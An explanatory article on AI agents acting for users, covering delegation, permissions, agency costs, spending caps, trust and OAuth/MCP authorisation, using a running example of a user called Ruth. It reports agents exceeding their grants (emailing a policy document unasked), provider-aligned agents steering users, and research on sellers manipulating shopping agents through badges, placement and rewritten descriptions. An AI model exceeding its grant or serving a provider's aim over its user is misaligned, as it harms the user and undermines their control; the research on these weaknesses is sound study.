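# AI agents acting on behalf of people: how authority is delegated, limited and withdrawn

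## What it means for software to act on someone's behalf

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions, such as opening a web page, sending a message or placing an order. Most of today's agents run on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots like ChatGPT. Unlike a plain chatbot, an agent changes things outside the conversation, often using somebody's accounts, data and money. Britain's regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications work together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* similarly describes a shift from AI as a tool to AI as an agent that plans and carries out work for its users.

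Suppose a woman called Ruth tells the assistant on her phone to book her a dental check-up this month. The assistant looks in her calendar for free time, signs in to her account with her dental insurer to see which practices her plan covers, and reserves a slot on one practice's booking page. Ruth is the user, or principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The assistant is the agent, and the company that builds and runs it is the provider. The calendar, the insurer's site and the booking page are services, meaning whatever the agent deals with for Ruth. Lawyers use the word "agent" in an older and narrower sense, and whether Ruth's assistant could ever fit it is a separate question.

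### What Ruth hands over

Delegation means giving another party the power to act on your behalf. If an agent books a dental appointment for Ruth, the appointment is hers, and so is the bill if she doesn't turn up. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how agents fail the people who use them, gave its participants a similar definition, describing delegating as assigning an agent the authority to complete a task, while the person may still monitor, review or comment on the work. Asking a chatbot to recommend a dentist is not delegation in this sense, because Ruth would still make the booking herself.

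*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the technical research, distinguishes several more terms that everyday speech blurs. Authority is the whole range of resources an agent may use and effects it may produce. A permission is a single item within that range, such as reading the calendar or making a booking. A grant is the act, or the record, by which Ruth gives the agent part of her own authority under stated conditions. The grant's scope is the set of limits in those conditions (which data, which operations, how much money, until when). Ruth cannot grant more authority than she has. If she is using a work account, her employer's policies also limit what she can grant.

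An approval is Ruth's explicit yes to one action, given when the agent asks. It is narrower than a grant and comes later. If the practice asks for a deposit and the agent checks with her first, her approval covers only that deposit, unless she also widens the grant.

Discretion is the range of choices left to the agent within its permissions. Ruth did not name a dentist or a day, so the agent picks. Discretion and authority can vary separately. An agent with access to every account Ruth owns has little discretion if it must ask before each step, while one that can only book at a single practice may still have thirty slots to choose from. *Designing Loyalty*, a brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, notes that some products pause for approval before each action and others run entire workflows unsupervised. The developer, the company deploying the agent or the user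 may make that choice, and the brief argues that it matters a good deal which of them does.

A tool is a function the agent can call, such as "send email". An agent is not authorised to use a tool just because the tool is available. Ruth's assistant has an email tool because she uses it for correspondence on other days. The tool remains available during the dental errand, but the errand does not entitle the agent to write to her boss. Similarly, permission to read a document does not include permission to send it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It needs separate authorisation to read the records, pass them to an outside processing service, share a draft with a second agent for review, and deliver the result, because each step gives the information to a new recipient. Ruth's agent may open her policy document to find out what the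 plan covers, but it needs separate authorisation to forward the document to the practice.

Authentication establishes who is making a request. Authorisation determines whether that party may do what it asks. Auditability means that someone can later reconstruct, from reliable records, who did what and under whose authority. An insurer can authenticate a request without knowing whether it was authorised. A correct password shows that the login is Ruth's, but not whether Ruth wanted her agent to change her plan.

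### Ability, permission and wish

An agent's abilities depend on its tools, its competence and what services will accept from it. Its permissions depend on the grant. Ruth's wishes are separate from both, and she has probably put only some of them into words. Suppose her grant lets the agent read her calendar and insurance details and book one check-up at any practice on her plan. Any given action may then be possible or not, permitted or not, and wanted or not, and all eight combinations can occur.

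| Able | Permitted | Wanted | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The agent books Thursday at four, at a practice near Ruth's home. |
| Yes | Yes | No | It books 7.30 on the morning after her overnight flight, a time her calendar showed as free. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The practice asks for proof of cover and the agent emails Ruth's policy document. She would gladly have agreed, but her grant covers only reading it. |
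| Yes | No | No | While signed in to the insurer's site, the agent moves Ruth to a dearer plan. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Ruth's favourite practice takes bookings only by telephone, and the agent cannot make calls. |
| No | Yes | No | A practice sixty miles away is also on the plan, and it too takes bookings only by telephone. |
| No | No | Yes | Ruth would like the agent to pay the deposit, but she has given it neither a card nor leave to spend. |
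| No | No | No | The agent has no login for her brother's insurance account and no leave to enter it, and Ruth does not want it there. |

Access controls could not have prevented the 7.30 appointment, because every operation was within the agent's permissions. Only a fuller instruction or a question to Ruth would have prevented it. The agent did exceed its authority by emailing the policy document, even though the booking goes ahead and Ruth is content. Next time, she might mind what it sends. Zhou and Zhang point out that finishing a task successfully does not prove that the agent stayed within bounds.

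They also argue that anyone evaluating an agent should count the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as those the agent produced. By that standard, the more expensive insurance plan is a defect even if no agent ever selects it, because the login permits the change. The distant practice is harmless only until the provider adds a telephone tool. The agent can then make a booking Ruth does not want, even though nobody has changed the grant.

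### From shopping bots to agents that choose their own steps

The idea of software acting on someone's behalf is older than current AI agents. In 1987 John Sculley, then head of Apple, presented the "Knowledge Navigator", a video showing an imagined software assistant that talked with its user. The software agents of the 1990s were more modest. Shopping bots collected online prices for standard goods such as CDs, and personal agents sorted email or filled in web forms. Researchers argued over what separated an agent from any other program, and in 1997 Franklin and Graesser defined an agent as a program that reacts to its surroundings, acts autonomously, pursues goals and keeps running over time. These agents still followed procedures a programmer had written, so a shopping bot could return a price its owner had not foreseen but could not decide to open a store account.

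In the 2010s, large numbers of people began linking apps to their accounts, giving a budgeting app access to their bank transactions, for example, or a scheduling app access to their calendar. The user saw a screen listing the access requested and pressed "allow", and the service issued the app a token, a digital credential used in place of the password. Few people read these lists closely, but they were a useful guide to what an app would do, because its developers had decided that beforehand.

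Language-model agents broke that link. According to Stanford HAI, Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity, Meta and Microsoft have all put agents into browsers and apps since early 2025. Zhou and Zhang explain that programmers of a conventional distributed system specify in code which component calls which, and keep the instructions that control the system separate from untrusted data. A language-model agent works out its steps while it runs, from a context that contains both the user's instructions and whatever the agent has just read. When Ruth states a goal, nobody knows which operations will follow, including Ruth, the provider and, in any useful sense, the agent.

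This makes authorisation harder. Different ways of booking the same appointment can involve different data. The agent might book on the practice's own page, or through a commercial booking site that would then hold Ruth's date of birth and insurance number. Ruth may permit the first without permitting the second. Permission written in advance therefore has to let the agent find out what the task requires while limiting what it does with what it finds.

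The agent also reads text that bears on its decisions. The practice may state on its page that new patients must upload a medical history. That may be a good reason for the agent to go back to Ruth, but the practice cannot authorise the upload on her behalf. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information that may influence a decision and a source with the authority to permit one. A human assistant would rarely confuse the two, but a language model receives both as words in the same context, so the system around it has to keep track of where each came from.

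Delay can also cause problems. Suppose the agent puts Ruth on three waiting lists on Monday, she books elsewhere on Wednesday, and one of the practices confirms a slot on Friday. The agent had her full authority when it made the request, but she no longer wants the appointment. Zhou and Zhang conclude that authorisation has to stay attached to the operations themselves and to the conditions under which they take effect, so checking only the opening instruction is not enough.

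### The "delegation economy" and its size

Business writers have started calling the commercial side of this the "delegation economy". Tsipursky (2026), in *The Delegation Economy Is Here*, applies the phrase to consumers who let software shop, schedule and bank for them, and argues that companies which earn permission to act will be closer to their customers' decisions and spending. The term has no agreed boundary, so what it covers can't be measured. Regulators prefer "agentic economy". *Agentic AI and consumers*, from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, accompanies a joint statement of 30 October 2026 in which the DRCF's members set out how existing law applies to personal agents. Delegation is economically attractive because searching, comparing and filling in forms take time, and agents may save people that time.

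Few people have used AI agents so far. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 2,021 US adults in March 2026 for the research group Epoch AI, using a panel recruited by random sampling. About half had used an AI service in the past week, and 9% of those had ever used a system that completed tasks autonomously, or roughly one adult in twenty. The true share may be slightly higher, because Ipsos asked only the past week's users. Chatbots are far more common. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that about half of US adults use them, and 24% use them daily.

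Later, less strict estimates are higher. A survey of 7,675 people, reported in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026), found that 8% of US adults used agentic AI and 18% called agents a good idea. The rise from about 5% could reflect six months of growth or different wording. Tsipursky cites the consultancy EY, which found that 16% of respondents across 23 markets had used AI that acts without human intervention and 10% had let an agent buy something. EY's rate was nearly one in four in a group of markets that includes India, mainland China and Brazil, so its average is a poor guide to Britain or the United States.

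Delegating work to AI is different from granting it access, and more widespread. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), 20% of 1,106 employed adults reported that AI now handles at least one task they used to pass to a coworker or contractor. Someone who has a chatbot draft a summary that a colleague once wrote would count toward that 20%, even if they gave the chatbot no access to anything.

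The Financial Conduct Authority's *AI Consumer Research*, an online survey of 5,026 UK bank customers commissioned in April 2026, includes the question that comes closest to counting grants of authority. It found that 16% used AI for at least one personal finance task. Of those, 14% gave it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software, which is about 2% of everyone surveyed, and for some of them the access may have been read-only. These figures are all self-reported. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) similarly reports that most studies of people who hand their judgement to AI measure intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and that few observe anyone relying on AI for a consequential decision.

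The surveys agree, at least on willingness to delegate, that people like having work done for them but want the final say. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) gave 289 US adults who had used AI before scenarios from nine areas of life. In their written answers, participants often favoured letting the AI do most of the work while they kept some oversight or the final decision. The paper therefore treats delegation as a mix of who executes, who leads, how the person and the AI collaborate, and who holds authority, any of which can change independently. The FCA survey described financial products at three levels of autonomy and found less support at each higher level. Among respondents, 36% would use an AI that only recommends, 30% one that acts with permission each time, and 20% one that acts alone within preset rules or goals.

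However, people's answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Among respondents who saw a product that watches their bank accounts and warns them of trouble but leaves every action to them, 24% said they would use it. Only 13% of all respondents said they would give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, although the product could hardly work without that access.

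## How much discretion to give an agent

Ruth could have booked her own check-up. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, treats delegating a task like hers as a trade-off between the quality of a decision and the effort of making it. Someone shopping for a gas grill, for example, might use an agent because they lack the information or patience to choose well themselves. They might also use an agent that chooses about as well as they would, or slightly worse, because it saves them most of the work.

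The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the cost of using markets helps explain how people organise firms. Buyers and sellers have to find out prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side keeps to them. Most of this work is handling information, which software does cheaply. Someone with a blocked drain might ring three plumbers, while an agent can ask thirty for quotes, book one and keep checking until the job is finished. Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to take on jobs that people would never have started because the search was not worth their time. Some of the clearest gains may come where firms profit from their customers' mistakes. For example, many people pay for phone contracts that do not fit how they use their phones, and an agent could compare their contract with their usage.

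An agent needs to know what its user wants, which is easier for some errands than others. Shahidi and colleagues contrast selling a house with buying one. A seller mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout, the neighbourhood and the resale value. Small errors in how the agent weighs each of these can combine to make it choose the wrong house. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to adopt agents more readily for tasks where fewer things matter.

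In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a published comment on the chapter, Rothschild objects to the standard researchers often use to judge agents. Many studies compare an agent with an almost all-knowing ideal, when the real alternative is a person with limited time and only a hazy idea of what they want. Rothschild also distinguishes assisting from transacting. If an agent searches for a washing machine and presents a shortlist, the fair test is whether the user would have found anything better alone. If it also negotiates and pays, a misunderstanding does much more harm. It may therefore make sense to give an agent wide discretion over searching but very little over buying.

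The two works also differ on where agents will matter most. Shahidi and colleagues expect them first in high-stakes markets where people already hire human agents, such as property and job search. Rothschild accepts that for the early stages, but expects later gains from small, frequent transactions, such as buying articles priced at a fraction of a cent. Answering an agent's questions is worthwhile when buying a house but impractical for each article, so an agent buying articles needs discretion from the start.

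### Agency costs without a self-interested agent

Economists call the expenses and losses that come from relying on somebody else "agency costs". Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided them into three parts in 1976. Monitoring is what the principal spends on watching the agent. Bonding is what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, for example by posting a deposit. Residual loss is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would have served the principal best. Suppose Ruth sells her house through an estate agent. She checks the paperwork, and the estate agent pays into a scheme that compensates wronged clients. The house may still sell for too little because the estate agent would rather close this week than wait for another buyer.

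Shahidi and colleagues point out that software gets no satisfaction from pay, so the bonuses and penalties that keep human agents honest don't work on an AI agent. There is still residual loss, meaning the welfare a user loses when the agent doesn't choose what is best for them. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) models an agent that ranks options by Û + b, where Û is its representation of the user's welfare and b is any other objective. Even when b is zero, the agent chooses wrongly if Û is wrong. The user still has to monitor the agent, which takes attention, and any bonding, or guarantee of good conduct, has to come from the provider, which can offer refunds or submit to audits.

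Û is usually wrong somewhere, because users cannot write down everything they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover. To test how well people explain their preferences, Ellis and Huang had 267 US adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI agent that would face similar choices. Their bonus could depend on the agent's choices, so they had reason to write carefully. Participants then made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would compare these with the agent's.

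An agent given only the written instructions matched 71% of the new choices, and one given only the 13 earlier choices matched 74%. Guessing would have matched about half. Two earlier choices were enough to do as well as the instructions. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and the main results held when Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4. Instructions written by an AI facing the same task worked about as well as the choice data, so much of the gap between the two agents came from people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words. When asked to pick one of the two agents, people chose the one that suited them better no more often than chance.

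Lotteries are a narrow test, and Rothschild's objection applies to the remaining 26%. People do not always choose consistently, so part of the mismatch may come from the preferences themselves. Still, the experiment suggests that a provider should give an agent a few of its user's past decisions as well as the user's instructions. *Agentic Interactions*, a negotiation experiment, found that outcomes varied systematically with who wrote the agent's instructions.

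Nils Köbis and colleagues found in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025) that people may act less honestly when they delegate to a machine, and that the way they instruct it makes a difference. Besides leaving the agent guessing, a vague instruction can therefore let the user avoid asking outright for something improper.

When instructions don't cover a choice, the model makes it using its own defaults. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that when an instruction left a trade-off open, every model tested had a measurable default attitude to risk, and that this attitude shifted with the way the options were presented. Ruth might not think to tell an agent how much risk to take with a non-refundable booking. The agent's default would then apply, and a seller may be able to shift it by changing the layout of the offer.

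Even when a user describes a goal correctly and spells out the arithmetic, an agent can fail to work out which option meets it. Zhang and colleagues ran five models through 4,500 trials in which each chose a worker's weekly hours from a list showing after-tax income, unmet need and fatigue. When the list also showed a score for each option and the instructions asked for the highest, the models picked it almost every time. They picked it much less often when the instructions gave only the formula for the score, and almost never when they had only the underlying figures.

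Fuller instructions can also lead an agent to reveal private information about its user. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) gave a buying agent a written description of a consumer and let it talk to a seller. From the conversation alone, the seller's side could estimate almost exactly the most the consumer would pay, although the agent never disclosed the figure. Alavi and Nozari argue that no wording of the instructions can prevent this, because the agent reveals the user's budget by acting in line with the description. They propose changing the system's design to limit the information available to the agent, although the agent would then fit the user somewhat less well.

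The user sees very little of what the agent does, and may not be able to tell from results alone whether it is loyal or competent. If the agent comes back with a $400 bicycle, Ruth cannot tell whether it passed over a better one at $350. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for whole economies. Two populations can have identical incomes and respond identically to a tax, even though agents serve one population well and the other badly.

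An agent's discretion matters most when its provider has something to gain. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which the shop or platform supplies, as a bowling alley lends shoes to its customers. The platform's agent is convenient and has better access to the platform's data, but it may steer users towards what suits the platform. Rothschild describes such agents as aligned with the business, not with the consumer they claim to represent. According to The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who used its Sparky assistant spent roughly 35% more than those who did not. Sparky may not have caused the difference, since people planning a large shop may be more likely to use it.

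Experiments give better evidence that steering works. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues, with 2,012 participants, in which a chatbot promoted e-books that the researchers had randomly marked as sponsored. Many more people chose the sponsored books than when the same kind of sponsorship appeared in ordinary search results. However, the people the chatbot had persuaded were not significantly more likely than others to give up their book for a dollar, so the experiments did not show that the chatbot left them worse off.

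In the trials by Zhang and colleagues, some instructions added a second objective that conflicted with the worker's score. Claude mostly kept choosing the highest-scoring option. GLM mostly moved to shorter hours, GPT-mini to longer ones, and Qwen moved in both directions. A provider that inserts its own aim into an agent's instructions may therefore succeed with only some models, and the user would have no way of knowing which.

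### What sways a shopping agent

An agent can also choose badly without being told to. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and recorded just under 4,000 choices by each of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They shuffled the products' positions and assigned badges at random so they could measure the effect of each feature. All three models favoured lower prices, better ratings and more reviews, as a sensible shopper would, and were broadly as sensitive to price as human shoppers. Badges also had a large effect. The table shows how often each model would choose a product that it otherwise chose 10% of the time.

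| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

These results only partly support Shahidi and colleagues, who expect rational agents to resist advertising and the nudges firms build into their pages. The models discounted sponsored products, but they put great weight on a badge that the platform awards, which gives the platform a new way to direct purchases.

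Position mattered too. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first offset a doubling of its price. Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced its effect, but telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge. Users can evidently change how much weight an agent gives to things they think to mention, but instructions have little effect on some of its habits.

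Sellers can take advantage of this. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite the description of one product in each category without inventing features. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share of Gemini's purchases by 23.6 percentage points. The models also tended to concentrate their purchases on a few products, and an update to a model could change which ones. A user who gives the same agent the same errand a month later may get a different result because the provider has changed the model.

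Those were 2025 models, and position had weaker effects in later tests. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and compared them with data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more listings than people did, and a low ranking deterred them less. Once they had looked, position affected their choice mainly at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much a model reasons before answering. A cheaper or faster setting may therefore lead to a worse purchase.

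Models also differ widely. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), a hotel listed fifth was on average 3.7 percentage points less likely to be recommended than one listed first. Most models were close to neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) offered agents pairs of products and found that they took the first in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, rising to around 65% when there was little else to go on. It also compared the effect of sales cues with that of price differences. For GPT-4o, an older model, an appeal to authority had as much effect as a 19.8% difference in the price of headphones, while a claim of scarcity matched a difference of only 1.6%. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) had already concluded that superficial cues easily sway agents' choices. The evidence since then suggests that position is becoming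 less of a problem for users who pay for careful reasoning, but that persuasive wording and endorsements are a more persistent one.

### Setting a spending cap

If an agent's choices are biased in a known direction, the user can offset some of the bias by narrowing what the agent may do. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) summarises work from 1978 in which the economist Bengt Holmström set out the problem. The agent knows something the principal does not, and the principal cannot pay the agent by results, so the principal can only decide in advance which actions to allow.

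Suppose Ruth wants a second-hand bicycle. The right price for her depends on what is for sale and is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. Only the agent learns the right price. Ruth's loss is the square of the difference between the price paid and the right price, so a $200 error in either direction is four times as bad as a $100 error. The agent aims for a price b = $100 above the right one, perhaps because its provider earns a commission.

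Ruth could allow the agent no discretion and fix the price at $500, her best guess. Her expected loss would be 1,000²/12, or about 83,333, which corresponds to a typical error of $289. If she gave the agent complete freedom, it would overpay by $100 every time, for a loss of 100² = 10,000. This loss is much smaller, despite the agent's bias, because the agent knows what is for sale.

A cap does slightly better still. Call it C. When the right price is below C − 100, the agent pays $100 too much, as before. When the right price is higher than that, the agent pays exactly C. With squared losses, the best single price for a group of cases is the average of their right prices. The cap should therefore equal the average right price in the cases where it binds, which run from C − b to 1,000:

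C = (C − b + 1,000) / 2, which gives C = 1,000 − b = $900.

Moving the cap also changes which cases it affects, but a small move makes no difference at the boundary, because the agent pays the same price there with or without the cap. In 80% of cases the right price is below $800 and the agent overpays by $100, which adds 0.8 × 100² = 8,000 to the loss. In the other 20% the agent pays $900 while the right price lies between $800 and $1,000, which adds 0.2 × 200²/12, or about 667. The total loss is about 8,667.

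Ruth gains nothing by adding a minimum price, because this agent never pays too little. Holmström found the conditions under which a single permitted range is the best rule, and this example meets them. But the cap can be too low. At $800 the expected loss is 10,000, the same as with no cap, because the agent has to pass up too many bicycles that are worth the money.

| Agent's bias (b) | Best cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss with best cap | Loss with price fixed at $500 |
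|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000 | 0 | 0 | 83,333 |
| $100 | $900 | 10,000 | 8,667 | 83,333 |
| $300 | $700 | 90,000 | 54,000 | 83,333 |
| $500 | $500 | 250,000 | 83,333 | 83,333 |

At a bias of $300, Ruth does worse by giving the agent full freedom than by guessing, but she still does better with a capped agent. At a bias of $500, delegation gains her nothing. The agent would choose to pay at least $500 whatever it found, so under a $500 cap it always pays $500, which Ruth could have done herself. The table agrees with Holmström's general result that the principal should allow more discretion as the agent's preferences come closer to the principal's own.

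The cap works because the agent always errs toward higher prices. If the agent has instead misunderstood Ruth, and is as likely to aim $100 too low as $100 too high, the $900 cap reduces the overpayments but not the underpayments, and the loss is about 9,333. If it has misread what she wants and buys a child's bicycle for $300, the cap does nothing, because the purchase is well within it. A spending limit is a sensible response to a provider that profits from higher prices, and it limits the damage from any mistake, but it doesn't help the agent understand the errand. Ruth should also keep the limit from the seller, who might otherwise raise the price to $900.

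### Formal and real authority

Ruth might prefer to let the agent find three bicycles and choose between them herself. Many people say they prefer this arrangement, but it may leave them with less control than they think. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Park (2026) explains in *Behavioural feasible set* that real authority goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. If the agent looks at sixty bicycles and shows Ruth three, she can reject all three, but she cannot choose one she has never seen. If all three pay the provider a commission, the provider earns one whichever she chooses, so her approval gives her very little control.

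This does no harm when the agent has better information than Ruth and pursues the same goals. Aghion and Tirole found a reason for a boss to give up formal authority. Employees whose boss cannot overrule them may put more effort into finding good options, since their work will not be wasted. Software doesn't need that incentive, so Ruth can keep her veto without reducing the agent's effort. Using the veto well takes attention, though, and people who face a stream of requests may start approving them unread. She has more real authority if she can see why the agent rejected the other fifty-seven, or if she occasionally runs a search of her own.

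Park describes "stacked delegation", in which an organisation delegates judgement to an AI system whose limits the vendor has already set. The vendor trains the model towards values such as safety and honesty, and the customer can adjust instructions and workflows but cannot undo the training. The same applies to a person using a commercial agent, so the vendor has made some of the choices before that person gives the agent a task.

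Park tested several models on 20 business dilemmas with two options each, adding context that gave legitimate reasons to change the recommendation. A comparison of Meta's Llama before and after this training showed that it made the model much less able to change its recommendation. The commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were at least about as rigid. Park also calculates how far context must shift a model from its default before both options become equally likely. On a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, the shift is about 0.51 units for a model that favours one option 90% of the time and about 1.61 for one that favours it 99% of the time. Some of this firmness protects people, since a model that never gave way would also refuse to be talked into something dangerous. But an organisation or user that needs a different balance may be unable to get it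 by writing better instructions.

### When to trust an agent with more

At most, Ruth could let an agent make any decision that comes up. A theorem published by Dorst and colleagues in 2021 shows how much trust this takes. Suppose the agent shares Ruth's goals and only their beliefs differ. She should be willing to delegate every possible decision if and only if she "totally trusts" the agent. This means that whenever she learns that the agent expects something to be worth at least a certain amount, she then expects at least that amount too. In symbols, E[X | agent's E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every amount t.

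A single gap between an agent's valuations and its user's is enough to rule out delegating every decision. Suppose Ruth's agent tends to overrate bicycles, and when it values one at $600 or more, she would expect the bicycle to be worth $550. If the agent can choose either the bicycle or $600 in cash, it will take the bicycle in exactly the cases where she would rather have the cash. She therefore does better by taking the cash herself for this decision.

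*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose values may differ from the user's. It proves that delegating every decision to such an agent requires near-perfect alignment. Ruth would have to agree with the agent's preferences between any two courses of action once she learned what it believed and valued. Hardly any human or artificial adviser would meet this condition. The bicycle agent, with its $100 bias, would not, yet using it reduced her expected loss from 83,333 to 10,000.

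Limited delegation requires much less. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a user who thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and will be offered a bet on it at some unknown price. Her agent will put the chance at either 60% or 40%, and she believes it is so cautious that 60% means certain rain and 40% means none. She should let it decide, whatever the price. If a bet that pays $1 if it rains costs 90 cents, the agent will turn it down even when rain is certain. She would disagree if she knew the agent's estimate, but she would also have turned the bet down on her own, so delegating leaves her no worse off.

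The agent's "reach", meaning the options open to it, can also change which decisions arise. An agent that can negotiate with thirty sellers at once brings Ruth offers she would never have seen, and perhaps commitments she would never have faced. She then has to compare how well she would do in the decisions she would face with how well the agent would do in the decisions it would face. A capable agent with somewhat different values may serve her better than a perfectly loyal one that can do little. An agent she trusts on every question may still be a poor choice if it gets her into worse situations. These results assume that both Ruth and the agent choose consistently, but *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports shifting attitudes to risk, which suggest that current models often do not. Herrmann and colleagues regard the assumption as a benchmark, and think delegating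 everything would be even more difficult with agents that are harder to understand.

A user must still decide how much to trust a new agent on the first day. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes starting from a weight α between 0 and 1 and changing it as evidence arrives. The organisation carries out α times the AI's recommendation plus (1 − α) times the recommendation of a process it has already validated. With α at 0.25, if the AI recommends investing $1,000 and the established process recommends $200, the organisation invests $400. The weight depends on the AI's record and the risks involved. The AI's stated confidence does not count as evidence that it deserves trust.

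Dixon compared this method in simulations with five simpler rules, including a fixed weight and a threshold for the AI's reported confidence. The method outscored all five when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a rule that quickly fell back on the established process did better. The scores measure how well each rule met the objectives Dixon set for it, so they are better evidence that the method works as designed than that it would improve decisions in a real organisation.

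Ruth could raise the agent's spending cap in steps, from $50 to $200 and then to $900, as its purchases turn out well. She will buy few bicycles, so most of the useful evidence would have to come from the provider's records of other users' purchases or from independent tests like those of Allouah and colleagues. When the provider updates the model, some of that evidence goes out of date, so she would have good reason to lower the cap until the new version has its own record.

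## How a service knows whom an agent acts for

A service can enforce limits on Ruth's agent only if it can tell the agent from Ruth. When the agent signs in to her dental insurer with her password, the insurer takes it for Ruth. If the agent then moves her to a more expensive plan, the insurer has no reason to stop it and will record the change as hers.

Security engineers call this impersonation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard, distinguishes it from delegation. Within the rights an impersonator holds, the service cannot tell it from the user. A delegate keeps its own identity, and the service knows that it is acting for somebody else. Impersonation can still be narrow, since the standard allows an impersonating credential that covers a few permissions, expires quickly or works only once. The two arrangements may therefore let an agent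 do exactly the same things, and differ only in whether the service can tell the agent from the user.

Agents that work through a browser, clicking and typing as a person would, usually impersonate the user as well. If Ruth has already logged in, the agent doesn't need her password, because the site accepts whatever comes from that browser session. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, notes that such agents bypass the controls services place on programs. Their actions are nearly impossible to tell from the user's. Agents that connect to a service's programming interface are often no easier to spot, because many services log their requests exactly as they log the user's.

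| | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| What the insurer can refuse | Only what it would refuse Ruth | Plan changes by an agent, while Ruth can still make them |
| What its log shows | Ruth changed the plan | The agent changed the plan for Ruth |
| How it can undo mistakes | Ruth has to pick out the agent's changes herself | The insurer can find every change the agent made |
| How Ruth shuts the agent out | She changes her password or ends the session | She withdraws the agent's credential and keeps her own login |

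Some of the agent's changes can't be undone, even after they are found. The insurer can restore Ruth's old plan, but nobody can recall a sent email. A service that recognises agents can also block them all, whatever their users want.

### An OAuth grant, step by step

Most delegation on the internet uses OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the "allow" screens that apps show. Suppose Ruth's assistant has to check when she is free. Ruth controls her calendar data, the calendar service holds it, and the assistant requests access to it. An authorisation server, often run by the same company as the calendar, signs Ruth in and issues the credentials.

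Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) adapts this procedure to AI agents. The protocol, known as MCP, is a common way of connecting language models to outside tools, and Anthropic introduced it in 2024. With a calendar that follows its rules, the grant works like this:

1. The assistant requests Ruth's free times. It has no token yet, so the calendar rejects the request. The reply states which permission the assistant needs, such as `events.read`, and points it towards the right authorisation server.
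2. The assistant identifies itself to that server. The preferred method is to give the address of a page on which the assistant's maker describes it.
3. The assistant sends Ruth's browser to the authorisation server, along with the permission it wants and the service it wants to use. It also makes up a random secret and sends a scrambled version.
4. Ruth signs in on the authorisation server's own page, so the assistant never sees her password. A consent screen tells her that the assistant wants to view her events, and she presses "allow".
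5. The server returns her browser to the assistant with a one-time code. If the reply names its sender, the assistant checks that this is the server it started with.
6. The assistant sends the code back with the original secret. The server scrambles the secret again and, if the result matches the version from step 3, issues an access token. A thief who copied the code from the browser would not have the secret.
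7. The assistant repeats its request with the token attached, as it must for every later request. The calendar checks that the token is genuine and unexpired, that it covers the request, and that the server issued it for this calendar.
8. The token expires, perhaps after an hour. The assistant can then send Ruth through the process again or present a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the server may have issued with the first one.

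The checks in step 7 prevent the assistant from using a read-only grant to make changes. If the assistant tries to add an appointment, the calendar should refuse and name the missing permission, and the assistant can then ask Ruth for it. The calendar also has to check that the token was issued for use at the calendar. If services skip this check, a dishonest tool that received a token from Ruth's assistant could use it at another service that trusts the same authorisation server.

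### Naming the agent in the token

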